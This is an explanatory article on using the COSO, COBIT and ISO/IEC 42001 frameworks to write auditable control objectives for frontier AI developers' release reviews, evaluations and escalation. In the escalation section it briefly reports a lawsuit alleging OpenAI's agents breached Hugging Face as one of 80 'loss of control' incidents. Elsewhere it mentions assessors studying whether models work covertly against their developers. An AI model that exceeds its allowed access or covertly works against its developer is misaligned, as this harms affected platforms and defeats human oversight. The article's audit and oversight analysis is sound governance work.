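# COSO, COBIT and ISO/IEC 42001 as sources of control objectives for AI safety

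## What is a control objective, and which decisions at a frontier developer need one?

Accountants and auditors use the term "internal control" for the arrangements that keep an organisation's work going as intended, such as rules on who must approve a payment, which entries a second person checks, and what a computer system blocks. The idea is most familiar from company accounts. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) explains that controls there are meant to give reasonable assurance that the financial statements are reliable, and that internal control covers more than financial reporting. Professional bodies have published catalogues of what an organisation's controls should achieve. Three of the best known are COSO's internal control framework, COBIT and Annex A of the standard ISO/IEC 42001.

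In September 2026, it became a practical question whether such catalogues can serve a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that month on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each signatory is to have controls over its models, an internal team that checks whether they work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories did not settle on a single method of testing, and nobody has yet agreed what the auditors should check for.

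### From a risk to a test

Suppose a developer requires six capability evaluations before it releases a model. These test what the model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous. In the last week before release, the team retrains the model and reruns five of the evaluations. It forgets the sixth, which measures skill at breaking into computer networks, and releases the model. The risk is that the developer releases a model without completing every required evaluation.

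A control objective states what must be true for the company to avoid a particular failure. One example is "The company releases no model before reviewers have gone through every required evaluation." This objective doesn't specify how the company should meet it. *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard for auditing internal control at American listed companies, defines a control objective as "a specific target against which to evaluate the effectiveness of controls".

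A control, or control activity, is the action, rule or system setting by which the company meets the objective. Here it might be a release system that will not serve a model to customers until a reviewer from outside the model's team has signed a list of evaluations, each linked to a result for that exact version of the model. The PCAOB would call this a preventive control. A weekly comparison of live models with evaluation records would be a detective control, and it would find a missing evaluation only after customers already had the model.

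An auditor can now run two tests. The first, a test of design, checks whether the control would meet the objective if people performed it as described. The auditor asks staff how the control works, watches it, reads the documents, and perhaps follows one release from first request to launch (a "walkthrough"). Suppose the auditor finds that the product team writes the list afresh for every release. The design is then deficient even if everyone follows instructions, because a forgotten evaluation leaves no empty line for the reviewer to notice. The reviewer signs in good faith, and the model ships without that evaluation.

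A test of operating effectiveness checks whether people performed the control as designed throughout a period, and whether they had the authority and competence to do so. The auditor compares the time of each signature with the time of each launch for the past year's releases. For one or two releases, the auditor also rebuilds the list from scratch to see whether it comes out the same. The PCAOB ranks this step, called re-performance, as the strongest kind of evidence, above reading documents, watching and asking. Asking alone is never enough. A junior reviewer who could not in practice delay a launch that the chief executive has already announced fails the test, even if the reviewer signed.

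An auditor has far fewer cases to test when a control covers model releases rather than financial accounts. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts major model releases at roughly one every 110 days, so a control that runs once per release leaves about three records a year. Even several times that pace would leave only about a dozen, while a control over supplier payments might leave thousands. The PCAOB accepts that a control can show some deviations and still count as effective. But with three releases, one deviation is a third of the evidence, and it is hard to see how an auditor could still conclude that the control was effective.

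The objective has to come first because "deficient" has no meaning without one. An auditor with no stated objective can describe a control but has no grounds for faulting it. Under the PCAOB's definition, a design is deficient when a control necessary to meet the objective is missing, or when the company would miss the objective even if the control ran perfectly. Suppose a reviewer working through the signed list sees that the model is alarmingly good at network intrusion and signs, since the list only requires that someone review the result. The control worked for the objective above. If the objective were instead "the company releases no dangerous model without matching safeguards", the same list and signature would show a design deficiency.

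The PCAOB does not let auditors infer that a control is effective from the absence of errors in the accounts; they have to test the control itself. They must also judge the severity of a deficiency by what could reasonably have gone wrong, whether or not it did. By the same reasoning, a skipped evaluation is a control failure even if the model proves harmless.

### The decisions that need objectives

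Much of what frontier developers have promised about dangerous models is in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on thresholds, evaluations, safeguards and who decides. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which the developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards or stop. One might be the ability to give real help to someone building a biological weapon. Gomez and colleagues report that recent models had crossed thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which triggered stronger protections.

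Three processes turn such a policy into decisions. The first is the pre-deployment safety review, which approves a model's release, attaches conditions to it or blocks it. Typically the team that built the model presents the case, a safety group weighs the evaluation results and planned safeguards, and a senior executive decides. The board may also be involved. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, notes that under the first version of OpenAI's framework the board could overrule senior management. An auditor would hope to find a dated record of the decision that names who made it and includes the results they relied on, any conditions, and any dissent.

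Capability evaluation starts during training, when the developer's own researchers test the model at checkpoints. Before release, a separate team may test it again with prompts the development team has not seen, and outside organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular examine particular capabilities. Evaluation involves more decisions than release does, and they are less visible. The developer has to decide which evaluations to run, which version of the model to test, how hard to try to draw a capability out, and whether a result crosses a threshold. A usable record would hold the test set-up, the transcripts and scores, and someone's written judgement of what the scores mean.

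Escalation means passing a concern, a threshold result or an incident to someone with authority to act, within a set time. It can start with an engineer who sees a model behave oddly, an evaluator with a bad result or an alarm from a monitoring system. The person who receives it decides whether to stop, restrict, investigate or carry on. The record should show when someone first raised the matter, when it reached a person who could act, and what that person decided. Escalation is the hardest of the three to audit from records, because a concern that nobody raised leaves no record. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI and alleges that a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". This is one side's claim, but if the figure is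 even roughly right, an auditor would have dozens of escalation records to follow at a single company.

### The case for testing them

Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made an early and detailed case that somebody inside these companies should do such testing. He defines internal audit as a team that evaluates the company's risk management, control and governance, is independent of senior management, and reports to the board. His main argument is that outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. A chief audit executive tells the board how far it can trust the chief risk officer's report on the size of the risks.

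A developer may never run certain evaluations, and the people who test a model during training are often the people who built it, which gives them reason to play down a worrying result. Schuett would therefore have auditors examine how the company chooses its evaluations and sit in when staff discuss the results. The frameworks he read, as they stood in 2024, committed developers to pause if their safeguards were inadequate, though developers have since revised the frameworks, including the pause commitments. Because a pause is extremely costly, staff have strong incentives to conclude that the safeguards are adequate, and may comply with the framework only on paper. To check, auditors could attend the meetings, interview people and read the documents. For escalation, he suggests internal audit as a contact point for whistleblowers, since it does not answer to the managers an employee might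 want to report.

The studies he cites link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but these are associations from other industries, and a well-run company may be more likely to have both. He uses OpenAI's boardroom crisis of November 2023 as a cautionary example, but admits that it is hard to tell whether an audit function would have changed anything. He also acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that it is limited by its auditors' ability to recognise a practice that does not work. The last limit seems the most serious here, because an auditor trained on payroll will notice a missing signature but may well not notice that an evaluation was far too easy.

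Two years later, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at frontier developers extended to company-wide governance or to compliance with safety frameworks. The existing assurance consisted of outside testing of particular capabilities and safeguards, plus security certificates. They place release gates and escalation in a "governance-level" audit, and argue that its findings stay valid longer than those of model tests because governance structures change infrequently. This is plausible for the structures but less so for how people behave within them, since a review committee can start to rush its reviews while keeping the same charter and members.

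Outside scrutiny of frontier developers has grown in 2026, but little of it covers release approvals or escalation. According to ITPro, the four organisations that OpenAI named in November as its first embedded assessors will study whether models work covertly against their developers, how training shapes models, and how good OpenAI's monitoring and alignment evaluations are. Some of this work bears on capability evaluation in a broad sense, but none of the assignments, as described, tests release approvals or escalation. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complained of narrow scopes and limited access to staff. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic, which chose Accenture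 as its first embedded evaluator, also concedes that standards for access, reporting and funding are unsettled.

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic became publicly traded on 19 November 2026. American securities rules will in time require its management to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting. This control testing will not cover whether anybody reviewed the sixth evaluation.

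### Borrowing a catalogue

An auditor who arrives at a frontier developer could write every control objective from scratch. Few would want to. An existing catalogue gives the auditor and the company a shared vocabulary, and there is a profession of people already trained to test against it. Its wording has also been through years of argument between companies and their auditors, which tends to expose sentences that nobody can test. (This last advantage belongs to the older catalogues; ISO/IEC 42001 has had little time to acquire it.)

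The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) is a joint body of five American accounting and finance associations. Its framework sets out principles of internal control for organisations of any kind. The PCAOB uses this framework as its example when it shows auditors how to name, in their report, the criteria they measured a company against.

COBIT is a framework of objectives for governing and managing an organisation's technology. It comes from ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and govern information technology.

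ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and a company can be certified against it. Its Annex A lists reference controls, and the company must either include each one or justify leaving it out.

Borrowing control objectives from a catalogue can lead auditors to test what it lists instead of what matters. If no entry covers how hard the evaluators tried to draw out a dangerous capability, the final report can be accurate in every line and still miss the most important weakness. To guard against this, the PCAOB has auditors start by asking what could go wrong and then choose controls by the risk they address. That works well in accounting, where everybody knows the bad outcome is a material misstatement, but people disagree about which bad outcomes belong on the list at a frontier developer.

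Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want audits to cover companies' safety decision-making as well as their models, warn that auditing could devolve into a "checkbox exercise", and would let auditors define the criteria rather than validate an approach the company has preselected. Letting auditors define the criteria is hard to reconcile with the PCAOB's rule that auditors use the same control framework as management. The rule does little harm in finance, because the framework must be suitable and recognised, and COSO's comes from outside the company. But a frontier developer writes its own safety framework, so an auditor who simply adopted it would be letting the company choose the criteria for its own audit.

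A catalogue entry therefore needs a check before anyone uses it on a safety process. The fit rating is this reference's four-step judgement of how much work it would take to use an entry that way. None of the three publishers uses this rating. The entries below are invented, and each is rated for the objective about reviewing every required evaluation before release.

| Fit rating | What the auditor would have to do | Invented entry |
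| --- | --- | --- |
| Fits as written | Test against the entry as it stands | "Nobody releases a product before reviewers have gone through all required tests." |
| Fits after rewording | Swap in the right nouns and keep the requirement | "Nobody puts a software change into service before a reviewer has gone through its acceptance tests." |
| Gives a heading only | Supply the requirement, with only the topic as a guide | "The organisation manages its releases responsibly." |
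| Absent | Find the objective somewhere else | None |

The most important distinction is between the second step and the third. At the second step, an auditor can test the catalogue's objective after only replacing terms, such as "software change" with "model" and "acceptance tests" with "required evaluations". At the third, the auditor must also decide what has to be true, by when and on whose authority, which means writing the objective and taking only the topic from the catalogue. People will disagree about particular entries, and a broad principle can seem to fit better than it does because almost any safety process falls under it somewhere.

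## What does COSO's internal control framework ask for?

COSO's *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013), which updated a 1992 original, defines internal control as a process, carried out by the board, management and other staff, that gives reasonable assurance that the organisation will achieve its objectives. The framework is meant for any organisation, including government bodies and non-profits. Its principles are deliberately broad, and managers and directors have to judge how much control is enough.

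Those objectives fall into three categories. Operations objectives concern how effectively and efficiently the organisation works, including its performance goals and the protection of its assets. Reporting objectives concern the reliability, timeliness and transparency of its reports, including non-financial reports since 2013. Compliance objectives concern laws and regulations. COSO has no separate category for preventing harm to outsiders. An objective about dangerous models would probably go under operations, or under compliance if a law required it. An objective about the accuracy of a published safety report would go under reporting.

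The category matters because COSO offers less assurance about operations than about reporting and compliance. If a company's internal control system is effective, its board has reasonable assurance that the company's reports follow the applicable rules and that the company obeys the law. The board has similar assurance about operations only if outside events are unlikely to have much effect, or if the company can predict and mitigate them. Otherwise the board can be confident only that the company understands how well it is managing its operations. The board of a developer whose models attract skilled criminals arguably has only this weaker assurance.

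### Five components and seventeen principles

COSO divides internal control into five components and attaches principles to each. The table shortens their wording.

| Component | Principles |
| --- | --- |
| Control environment | 1. Commitment to integrity and ethical values. 2. A board that is independent of management and oversees internal control. 3. Clear structures, reporting lines and authority. 4. Competent people. 5. Individuals who answer for their control responsibilities. |
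| Risk assessment | 6. Objectives clear enough for the organisation to identify the risks to them. 7. Identification and analysis of those risks. 8. Attention to possible fraud. 9. Assessment of changes that could significantly affect internal control. |
| Control activities | 10. Controls that help bring risks down to acceptable levels. 11. General controls over technology. 12. Policies that set expectations and procedures that carry them out. |
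| Information and communication | 13. Relevant, good-quality information. 14. Communication inside the organisation. 15. Communication with outside parties. |
| Monitoring activities | 16. Ongoing or separate evaluations of whether the components are present and functioning. 17. Timely reporting of deficiencies to those who must correct them, including senior management and the board where appropriate. |

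Each principle comes with "points of focus". Deloitte's *Challenges and leading practices related to implementing COSO's "Internal Control — Integrated Framework"* describes these as important considerations when a company evaluates the design and operation of its controls. For example, one point under principle 16 is that evaluators should understand what they are evaluating. COSO does not require a company to assess every point separately, so two companies can satisfy the same principle in different ways.

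The framework is stricter about what counts as effective. A component or principle is "present" if it exists in the design and implementation of the company's controls, and "functioning" if it continues to exist in their operation. This is similar to testing a control's design and then its operating effectiveness, except that the auditor judges a whole principle, which a dozen controls might serve. The five components must also operate together, meaning that they jointly reduce the risk of missing an objective to an acceptable level. Under COSO's rule, a company with a major deficiency in any component or relevant principle cannot conclude that its system is effective.

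A company can apply this rule to a single objective. The consultancy Protiviti (2022) explains that all five components must still be present, functioning and operating together. Suppose a developer's release system blocks every launch that lacks a signed list of evaluations, but nobody has settled who may alter the system and nobody checks whether the lists are complete. The developer has a control activity but falls short on principles 3 and 16. If these gaps amount to a major deficiency, it cannot claim effective internal control over releases. An auditor would find this rule useful at a company that points to one impressive safeguard but has little else to support it.

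### Management sets the objectives

COSO treats objectives, which management sets, as a precondition of internal control. Principle 6 requires these objectives to be clear. Management should also consider whether they suit the organisation, but COSO gives auditors no test for whether an objective is too weak. It lists the suitability of objectives among the factors that can limit internal control.

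A developer could therefore adopt the objective "The company releases each model within six weeks of the end of training", build excellent controls around it, and have an effective system for that objective. COSO also expects the company to set its own risk tolerances, which determine the "acceptable level" of risk. The seventeen principles do not supply a safety process with objectives such as "The company releases no model before reviewers have gone through every required evaluation". They describe what a company needs to meet such an objective reliably once somebody has set it.

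COSO also lists other limitations: human judgement can be biased, people make simple errors, staff can collude to get round a control, and management can override one. Override is a particular problem for release decisions, because the executive with the strongest reason to launch may also have the power to set the control aside. Among the principles, the independent board in principle 2 comes closest to a remedy.

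### The 2026 paper on generative AI

COSO has since commissioned guidance on AI, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett et al., 2026), written by three accounting professors, a managing director at Ernst & Young and a finance director at Meta. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* dates its release to 23 February 2026 and advises companies to treat it as an extension of the 2013 framework, not as a rulebook. The guidance keeps the framework's five components and seventeen principles and sorts uses of generative AI into eight "capability types". A "capability" here is a job that a company gives to an AI tool, not one of the dangerous capabilities that frontier developers test for.

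| Capability type | Example from the paper |
| --- | --- |
| Data extraction and ingestion | Taking details from customer support emails |
| Data transformation and integration | Applying the same product categories across several online shops |
| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Matching supplier invoices to purchase orders |
| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Running account reconciliations, assigning follow-up tasks and compiling the results for review |
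| Judgment, forecasting and insight generation | Predicting customer demand |
| AI-powered monitoring and continuous review | Finding signs of equipment failure in sensor data |
| Knowledge retrieval and summarization | Condensing new privacy rules for a compliance officer |
| Human–AI collaboration | Writing code that a programmer then reviews |

Each type has a short profile with typical risks, controls under each of the five components, an example, suggested metrics, and "artifacts", which are the documents that show that a control exists and works. (The last profile appears under the heading of the seventh type, apparently by mistake, but its content is plainly about human–AI collaboration.)

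An AI tool for transaction processing and reconciliation might compare one subsidiary's record of a sale with another subsidiary's record of the purchase. It gives the match a confidence score and, if the score is high enough, posts the result to the accounts without asking anybody. In the profile for this use, Emett and his colleagues list four risks: the tool may misclassify transactions, staff may let the confidence threshold slip so low that the tool posts too much by itself, the same person may both configure the tool and review its work, and exceptions may go unnoticed.

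Under control environment, the company decides which roles may post entries and assigns different people to configure the tool and to review it. Under risk assessment, it works out how much money passes through the tool and how a dishonest employee might exploit a change to its settings. Under control activities, it validates the confidence threshold, sends exceptions to a queue for human review, locks the settings so that a change needs approval from several people, and periodically redoes some reconciliations by hand. Under information and communication, it keeps a full trail of unattended postings and records the reason for every override. Under monitoring, it tracks errors, reversals and the length of the exception queue, and reviews the tool's stability after each change.

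In the profile's example, someone set a currency conversion parameter wrongly, so the tool flagged many good matches as exceptions and the company closed its monthly books two days late. The fix was an automatic check of exchange rates each morning and a dashboard for the controller. The suggested metrics include the share of automatic postings within tolerance, the age of unresolved exceptions, and the rates of reversal and override. The artifacts include a posting policy and a register of thresholds.

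An auditor could test much of this. For example, "Require multi-party approval" for settings changes should leave a record of who approved each change and when. But the profile mostly lists controls and leaves the control objectives implicit. The auditor would still have to write an objective such as "The tool posts no entry automatically unless the match meets a validated threshold", and then judge whether the listed controls are enough to achieve it.

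### When a company relies on AI output

The evidence a company needs depends on whether it relies on the AI tool. Emett and his colleagues adopt a definition under which a company relies on AI when management depends on its output as part of the evidence that a control over financial reporting is well designed or works. For example, if a tool matches journal entries to supporting documents and a manager approves the entries after looking only at the tool's output, the company is relying on the tool. The company then has to document the prompt, configuration and model version, justify its sampling, show how it resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to support the control.

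If the tool only suggests matches, and an employee redoes all or a sample of them and documents the review, the paper counts this as non-reliance and accepts proportionately less evidence. This looks too generous when the employee redoes only a sample. If an employee redoes 50 of 5,000 matches, the company still depends on the tool, together with an inference from the sample, for the other 4,950.

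The definition covers only financial reporting, but the same question arises when a developer uses one model to grade another model's answers in a capability evaluation. The definition would need little rewording to cover that case.

### Guidance for users of AI

The paper's examples show that it is meant for companies that use generative AI. In its sample inventory of AI uses, an accounts department extracts fields from supplier invoices with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the inventory lists as "third-party". The risks to assess include personal data in the invoices and how often OpenAI updates the model. The paper has no profile for the decisions OpenAI itself makes before it ships an update.

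In a longer case, a legal team used a tool to search supplier contracts for "termination for convenience" clauses, which let a party end a contract without giving a reason. The tool was accurate on clean PDFs but much less accurate on scanned faxes. The team sent low-confidence faxes to people for review, and required reviewers to confirm the extracted clauses before anybody made a legal decision on them. When quarterly monitoring showed that a vendor's update to the text-recognition software had made results worse, the team went back to the old version within 24 hours. These are sensible controls for a customer, but a frontier developer has to decide whether to release the model to everybody, and customers cannot reverse that decision by rolling back their own copy.

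None of the eight profiles deals with whether a model is too dangerous to release, how hard to look for a dangerous capability, or when to stop training. The paper generally uses "deployment" to mean putting a tool to work inside a company's own processes. The profile on AI-powered monitoring is the closest to safety work, since developers also use AI to watch for misbehaviour by their models. It suggests, for example, that rules for suppressing alerts should expire and that a change to the detection logic should need two people. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) describes the paper as applicable to all entities. It applies to frontier developers in that their finance and legal departments use AI.

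Emett and his colleagues also leave aside traditional IT general controls, the basic controls over access, changes and operations on which a company's other computerised controls depend. They say that these controls, such as network security and change management for non-AI systems, remain necessary. Leaving them out is reasonable in a paper about generative AI, but a release gate depends on them. If any engineer can edit the release system's code, the signed list of evaluations offers no protection. The paper does extend principle 11 to AI by treating models, fine-tuning files and their settings as items that need access restrictions and approved changes. It also recommends an AI "bill of materials" for high-impact uses, with enough detail for an investigation, such as the model version, parameters and logs of prompts and outputs.

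### How COSO says to test

Principle 16 makes testing part of the framework. Ongoing evaluations are built into everyday work. For example, a supervisor might review the payments the system blocked each morning. Separate evaluations happen periodically, and management sets their scope and frequency based on the risks and the quality of the ongoing evaluations.

For generative AI, Emett and his colleagues recommend continuously tracking measures such as accuracy and the number of exceptions. They caution that this may miss a gradual decline. Each week's figures look much like the previous week's when the decline is slow. Separate evaluations can catch it, and Emett and his colleagues suggest tests on historical and hypothetical data, challenge sessions run by independent people, simulated attacks, and reviews of how well the controls are designed and how effectively staff operate them.

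The paper also describes five approaches to validating AI output. People can review the output, either by redoing everything or by sampling exceptions according to risk. The company can run the tool on test cases, including unusual ones. It can compare the output with that of independent models or a fixed algorithm. It can also monitor the output statistically for anomalies and drift. An outside party can review or certify the tool, which the paper recommends especially for high-risk uses and for systems from other companies. The right mix depends on the risks, the purpose of the control, the complexity of the system and the other controls in place.

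Most of these approaches measure the tool, which is only part of what an auditor needs to know. The contract tool might find 99% of clauses on a test set while the lawyer who should check its doubtful results approves them unread. The review control would then fail its test of operating effectiveness. Agreement between two models with similar training is also weak evidence, because both can make the same mistake.

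Emett and his colleagues suggest that the definition of a "control failure" "may need to evolve" because generative AI does not always give the same output for the same input. A company would set tolerance ranges for things such as accuracy, data leakage, bias, explainability, cybersecurity and how fast the model changes, and judge performance against these ranges instead of a single pass or fail.

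A tolerance range is a reasonable way to judge a tool that reads thousands of invoices, because some errors are certain and their number and severity matter. It works poorly for a control such as the sign-off before a release, where somebody either reviewed the sixth evaluation or didn't. A developer with three major releases a year also has too few cases for a range to mean much. Management would set the ranges, so a company under pressure could widen them until nothing counted as a failure. The paper offers the idea with suitable caution, under "Looking ahead", and an auditor should probably confine it to controls that an AI tool performs.

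### Where the detailed audit steps come from

COSO's framework does not specify how many records an auditor should sample or how to choose among dozens of controls. For financial reporting, those steps come mainly from guidance for management that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued in 2007 and from the PCAOB's auditing standard, AS 2201.

Both documents start from the risk of a material misstatement in the accounts and work down to the controls that address it. Suppose a developer charges customers by the amount of text its models process. Revenue is a large figure, so the auditor asks how it could be wrong. The metering system might miss some usage, so the auditor looks for a control that would catch the error, perhaps a monthly comparison of metered usage with invoices, and tests it. The assessment leaves out controls with no bearing on a material misstatement and requires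 stronger evidence for those that address greater risks. The SEC's guidance lets management draw some of its evidence from daily contact with the controls, but an outside auditor has no such contact and has to test them directly.

The two documents also set out levels of severity for deficiencies. A material weakness is a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement getting past the company's controls. A company with even one material weakness cannot call its internal control over financial reporting effective. COSO expects companies to judge their findings against criteria from regulators, recognised standard-setters, or management and the board. If regulators and standard-setters have set no criteria for a particular safety control, management and the board decide how serious its failure is.

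### What a stock listing changes

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the management of an American listed company to assess its internal control over financial reporting every year. Section 404(b) also requires an outside auditor's attestation unless the company is exempt (Ho, *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs*). Management needs a recognised framework for its assessment, and Deloitte calls COSO's the most commonly used.

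The revenue example shows why this leaves safety processes out. An auditor who works down from the accounts will reach usage meters, payroll and data-centre leases, but will not normally check whether anyone tested a model for skill at network intrusion, because no figure in the accounts depends on it. A safety failure becomes relevant to the audit when it costs money. If customers sue after an incident, the company may have to estimate its loss, and the auditor may test the controls over that estimate. Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, has made these assessments for about two decades, and they do not cover DeepMind's decisions about which models to release.

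Listed companies must also have disclosure controls, which get information that belongs in public filings to the people who prepare those filings. These controls are more relevant to safety, since investors may need to know about a serious incident. But they concern whether the company reported the incident properly, which it can do even after handling the incident badly. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned that new models might develop too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. Investors learn of the risk from this warning, but it does not require anyone to test the evaluations.

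Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SEC rules excuse a newly listed company from the management assessment in its first annual report. If Anthropic's financial year is the calendar year, its first assessment would cover 2027 and appear in early 2028. Under the current rules, the auditor's attestation would probably appear with it.

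The attestation may come much later, though. Seyfarth's *Less Is More?* (2026) describes an SEC proposal of May 2026 under which a company would need 60 months of public reporting, instead of 12, before it could enter the category that requires an attestation. For Anthropic that would mean late 2031 at the earliest, despite its size. Management would still have to make its own assessment. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, urged the SEC not to adopt the proposal in its current form, partly because it would make exemption from attestation the default for about 81% of the companies in the SEC's analysis. The SEC had not finalized the proposal by early November.

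OpenAI is further from having any of these duties. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, but by the end of September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had signalled that the company would not go ahead amid mounting safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

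## What does COBIT ask for?

COBIT 2019 sets out 40 objectives for how an organisation governs and manages its information and technology, in a main volume of about 300 pages. The objectives cover areas such as budgets, suppliers, staff, software projects, security and data. COSO devotes one of its seventeen principles to general controls over technology. Because a frontier developer's whole product is technology, one might expect COBIT to cover more of its work than a general framework for internal control does.

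### From control objectives to governance objectives

COBIT originally stood for Control Objectives for Information and Related Technologies. CIO's *What is COBIT?* explains that ISACA designed the first edition, in 1996, to help financial auditors cope with the growth of computer systems. The third edition, in 2000, added guidelines for managers and a scale for rating the maturity of each process. The Dutch journal Compact describes this as a move away from being purely an auditing tool, although the Sarbanes-Oxley Act soon gave auditors a new reason to use COBIT.

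COBIT 4.1, from 2007, had 210 control objectives in the auditor's sense, grouped under 34 processes. One called for procedures to back up and restore systems and data in line with business needs. COBIT 5 dropped the term in 2012 and divided its processes into "practices", which ISACA described as equivalent to the old control objectives. COBIT 2019 raised the number of processes from 37 to 40 and attached each to a "governance or management objective". According to First Reference, the three additions cover data, projects and assurance.

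The word "objective" can therefore mislead a newcomer. Objective APO14 in COBIT 2019 is titled "Managed Data", and no auditor could test a company against those two words. Anyone looking for control objectives in COBIT 2019 should start one level down, with its more than 200 practices.

In November 2026, ISACA released COBIT 7, the successor to COBIT 2019, with more detailed activities under its objectives and a new module for assessing performance, according to Help Net Security's *COBIT 7 adds AI risk scenarios to ISACA's governance framework* (2026). Most published guidance and most auditors' training still follow COBIT 2019.

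### Five domains

COBIT 2019 divides its objectives into five domains. The descriptions below draw on ISACA's *Employing COBIT 2019 for Enterprise Governance Strategy*.

| Domain | Number of objectives | What it covers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluate, Direct and Monitor (EDM) | 5 | The board's decisions and its oversight of management | EDM04, resource optimisation |
| Align, Plan and Organize (APO) | 14 | Organisation, strategy and supporting activities | APO11, quality |
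| Build, Acquire and Implement (BAI) | 11 | Defining, obtaining and installing systems | BAI11, projects |
| Deliver, Service and Support (DSS) | 6 | Running and supporting systems, including their security | DSS04, continuity |
| Monitor, Evaluate and Assess (MEA) | 4 | Checking performance, internal control and compliance | MEA02, internal control |

EDM is the only governance domain, and the other four are management domains. Suppose a developer's board considers how much of the company's computing power should go to safety research. The board evaluates the options, directs the chief executive to reserve a fifth, and monitors whether the researchers get it. Managers draw up the budget, buy the chips and allocate them among teams. If the researchers receive only a twentieth, management has failed to carry out the direction, and if the board doesn't find out, its monitoring has failed too.

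This split helps at a frontier developer, where the same few executives may propose a policy, carry it out and tell the board how well it is working. COBIT makes the board responsible for its own monitoring. But MEA is a management domain, so the board still depends on executives for information, a dependence that worried Schuett.

The COBIT entries closest to safety processes are BAI06 and BAI07 on making and accepting changes, EDM03 and APO12 on risk, and DSS02 and DSS03 on incidents and the problems that cause them.

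### One objective, layer by layer

ISACA's *COBIT 2019 Framework* gives each objective a purpose and related goals, then breaks it down into practices, activities and metrics. Suppose, for example, that a developer filters its models' training text to remove detailed instructions for making dangerous pathogens. The quality of the filtered data falls under objective APO14.

APO14 is meant to ensure that the company uses its critical data effectively to achieve its goals. Dangerous text matters under this wording only if the company has made safety one of those goals, or if the text threatens another goal, such as staying within the law. Like COSO, COBIT starts from management's objectives.

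Ten practices follow the purpose. The first is to define and communicate the organisation's data management strategy, roles and responsibilities (Kumar, *COBIT APO14.01*). APO14.04 calls for a data quality strategy, and others cover cleaning, archiving and backing up data. The filter fits most naturally under APO14.04, but the developer has to decide for itself what counts as a dangerous document and how many the filter may miss.

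Activities are the steps that make up a practice. For APO14.04, ITSM Docs' vendor guide *COBIT APO14.04* recommends setting standards for data quality, choosing indicators that reflect those standards, and reporting the results to the company's leaders. Someone at the developer might list the categories of text the filter must remove, plant a thousand known examples in a test set, and report how many got through.

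COBIT also suggests sample metrics for each practice, which are for managers to monitor and are not pass marks for an audit. A sensible metric here would be the share of planted documents that the filter catches. An auditor could conclude little from a result of 97%, however, until someone had decided what share was enough.

A responsibility chart then shows which roles are "responsible" for carrying out each practice and which are "accountable" for its result. Earlier editions also marked who should be consulted or informed, but COBIT 2019 leaves that to the company. The chart uses generic roles, such as the chief information officer and the data management function, which a frontier developer would have to match to its own posts. The head of pre-training, who decides what text goes into the model, has no obvious counterpart in the chart.

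COBIT also lists the information a practice needs and produces, and the relevant skills, policies, culture and supporting services. All of these are meant to work together. CIO Index's *What Is COBIT?* says that COBIT is not a checklist of controls, because governance takes more than documented controls.

The last layer is capability, which COBIT 2019 rates from 0 to 5 for each process. The scheme is adapted from CMMI, a model for rating how well organisations carry out their processes. COBIT also assigns each activity to a level, so an assessor knows which activities to look for. The examples in the last column are invented.

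| Level | Meaning | What an assessor might find at the developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The company lacks basic capability | Engineers download text and train on it |
| 1 | An incomplete, improvised set of activities more or less achieves the purpose | One engineer filters datasets when she has time |
| 2 | A basic but complete set of activities achieves the purpose | Every team filters its data, each in its own way |
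| 3 | The process is well defined and organised across the company | All teams follow one written procedure |
| 4 | The company also measures the performance of the process | A monthly report shows how many planted documents got through |
| 5 | The company uses those measurements to keep improving | Engineers study what got through and adjust the filter |

### Fitting COBIT to a company

Few companies need level 5 everywhere, and COBIT 2019 does not require a company to adopt all 40 objectives. A company decides which objectives matter most and what level to aim for with the help of eleven "design factors", including its strategy, size, risk profile, legal obligations and the threats it faces. ISACA introduced these factors because choosing content from earlier editions had depended heavily on the skill and judgement of whoever did it.

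The company first describes itself under each factor. A spreadsheet turns those descriptions into a score for each objective, and the company then adjusts the scores and sets its target levels. ISACA advises repeating this whenever the company's circumstances change, which could happen several times a year at a frontier developer.

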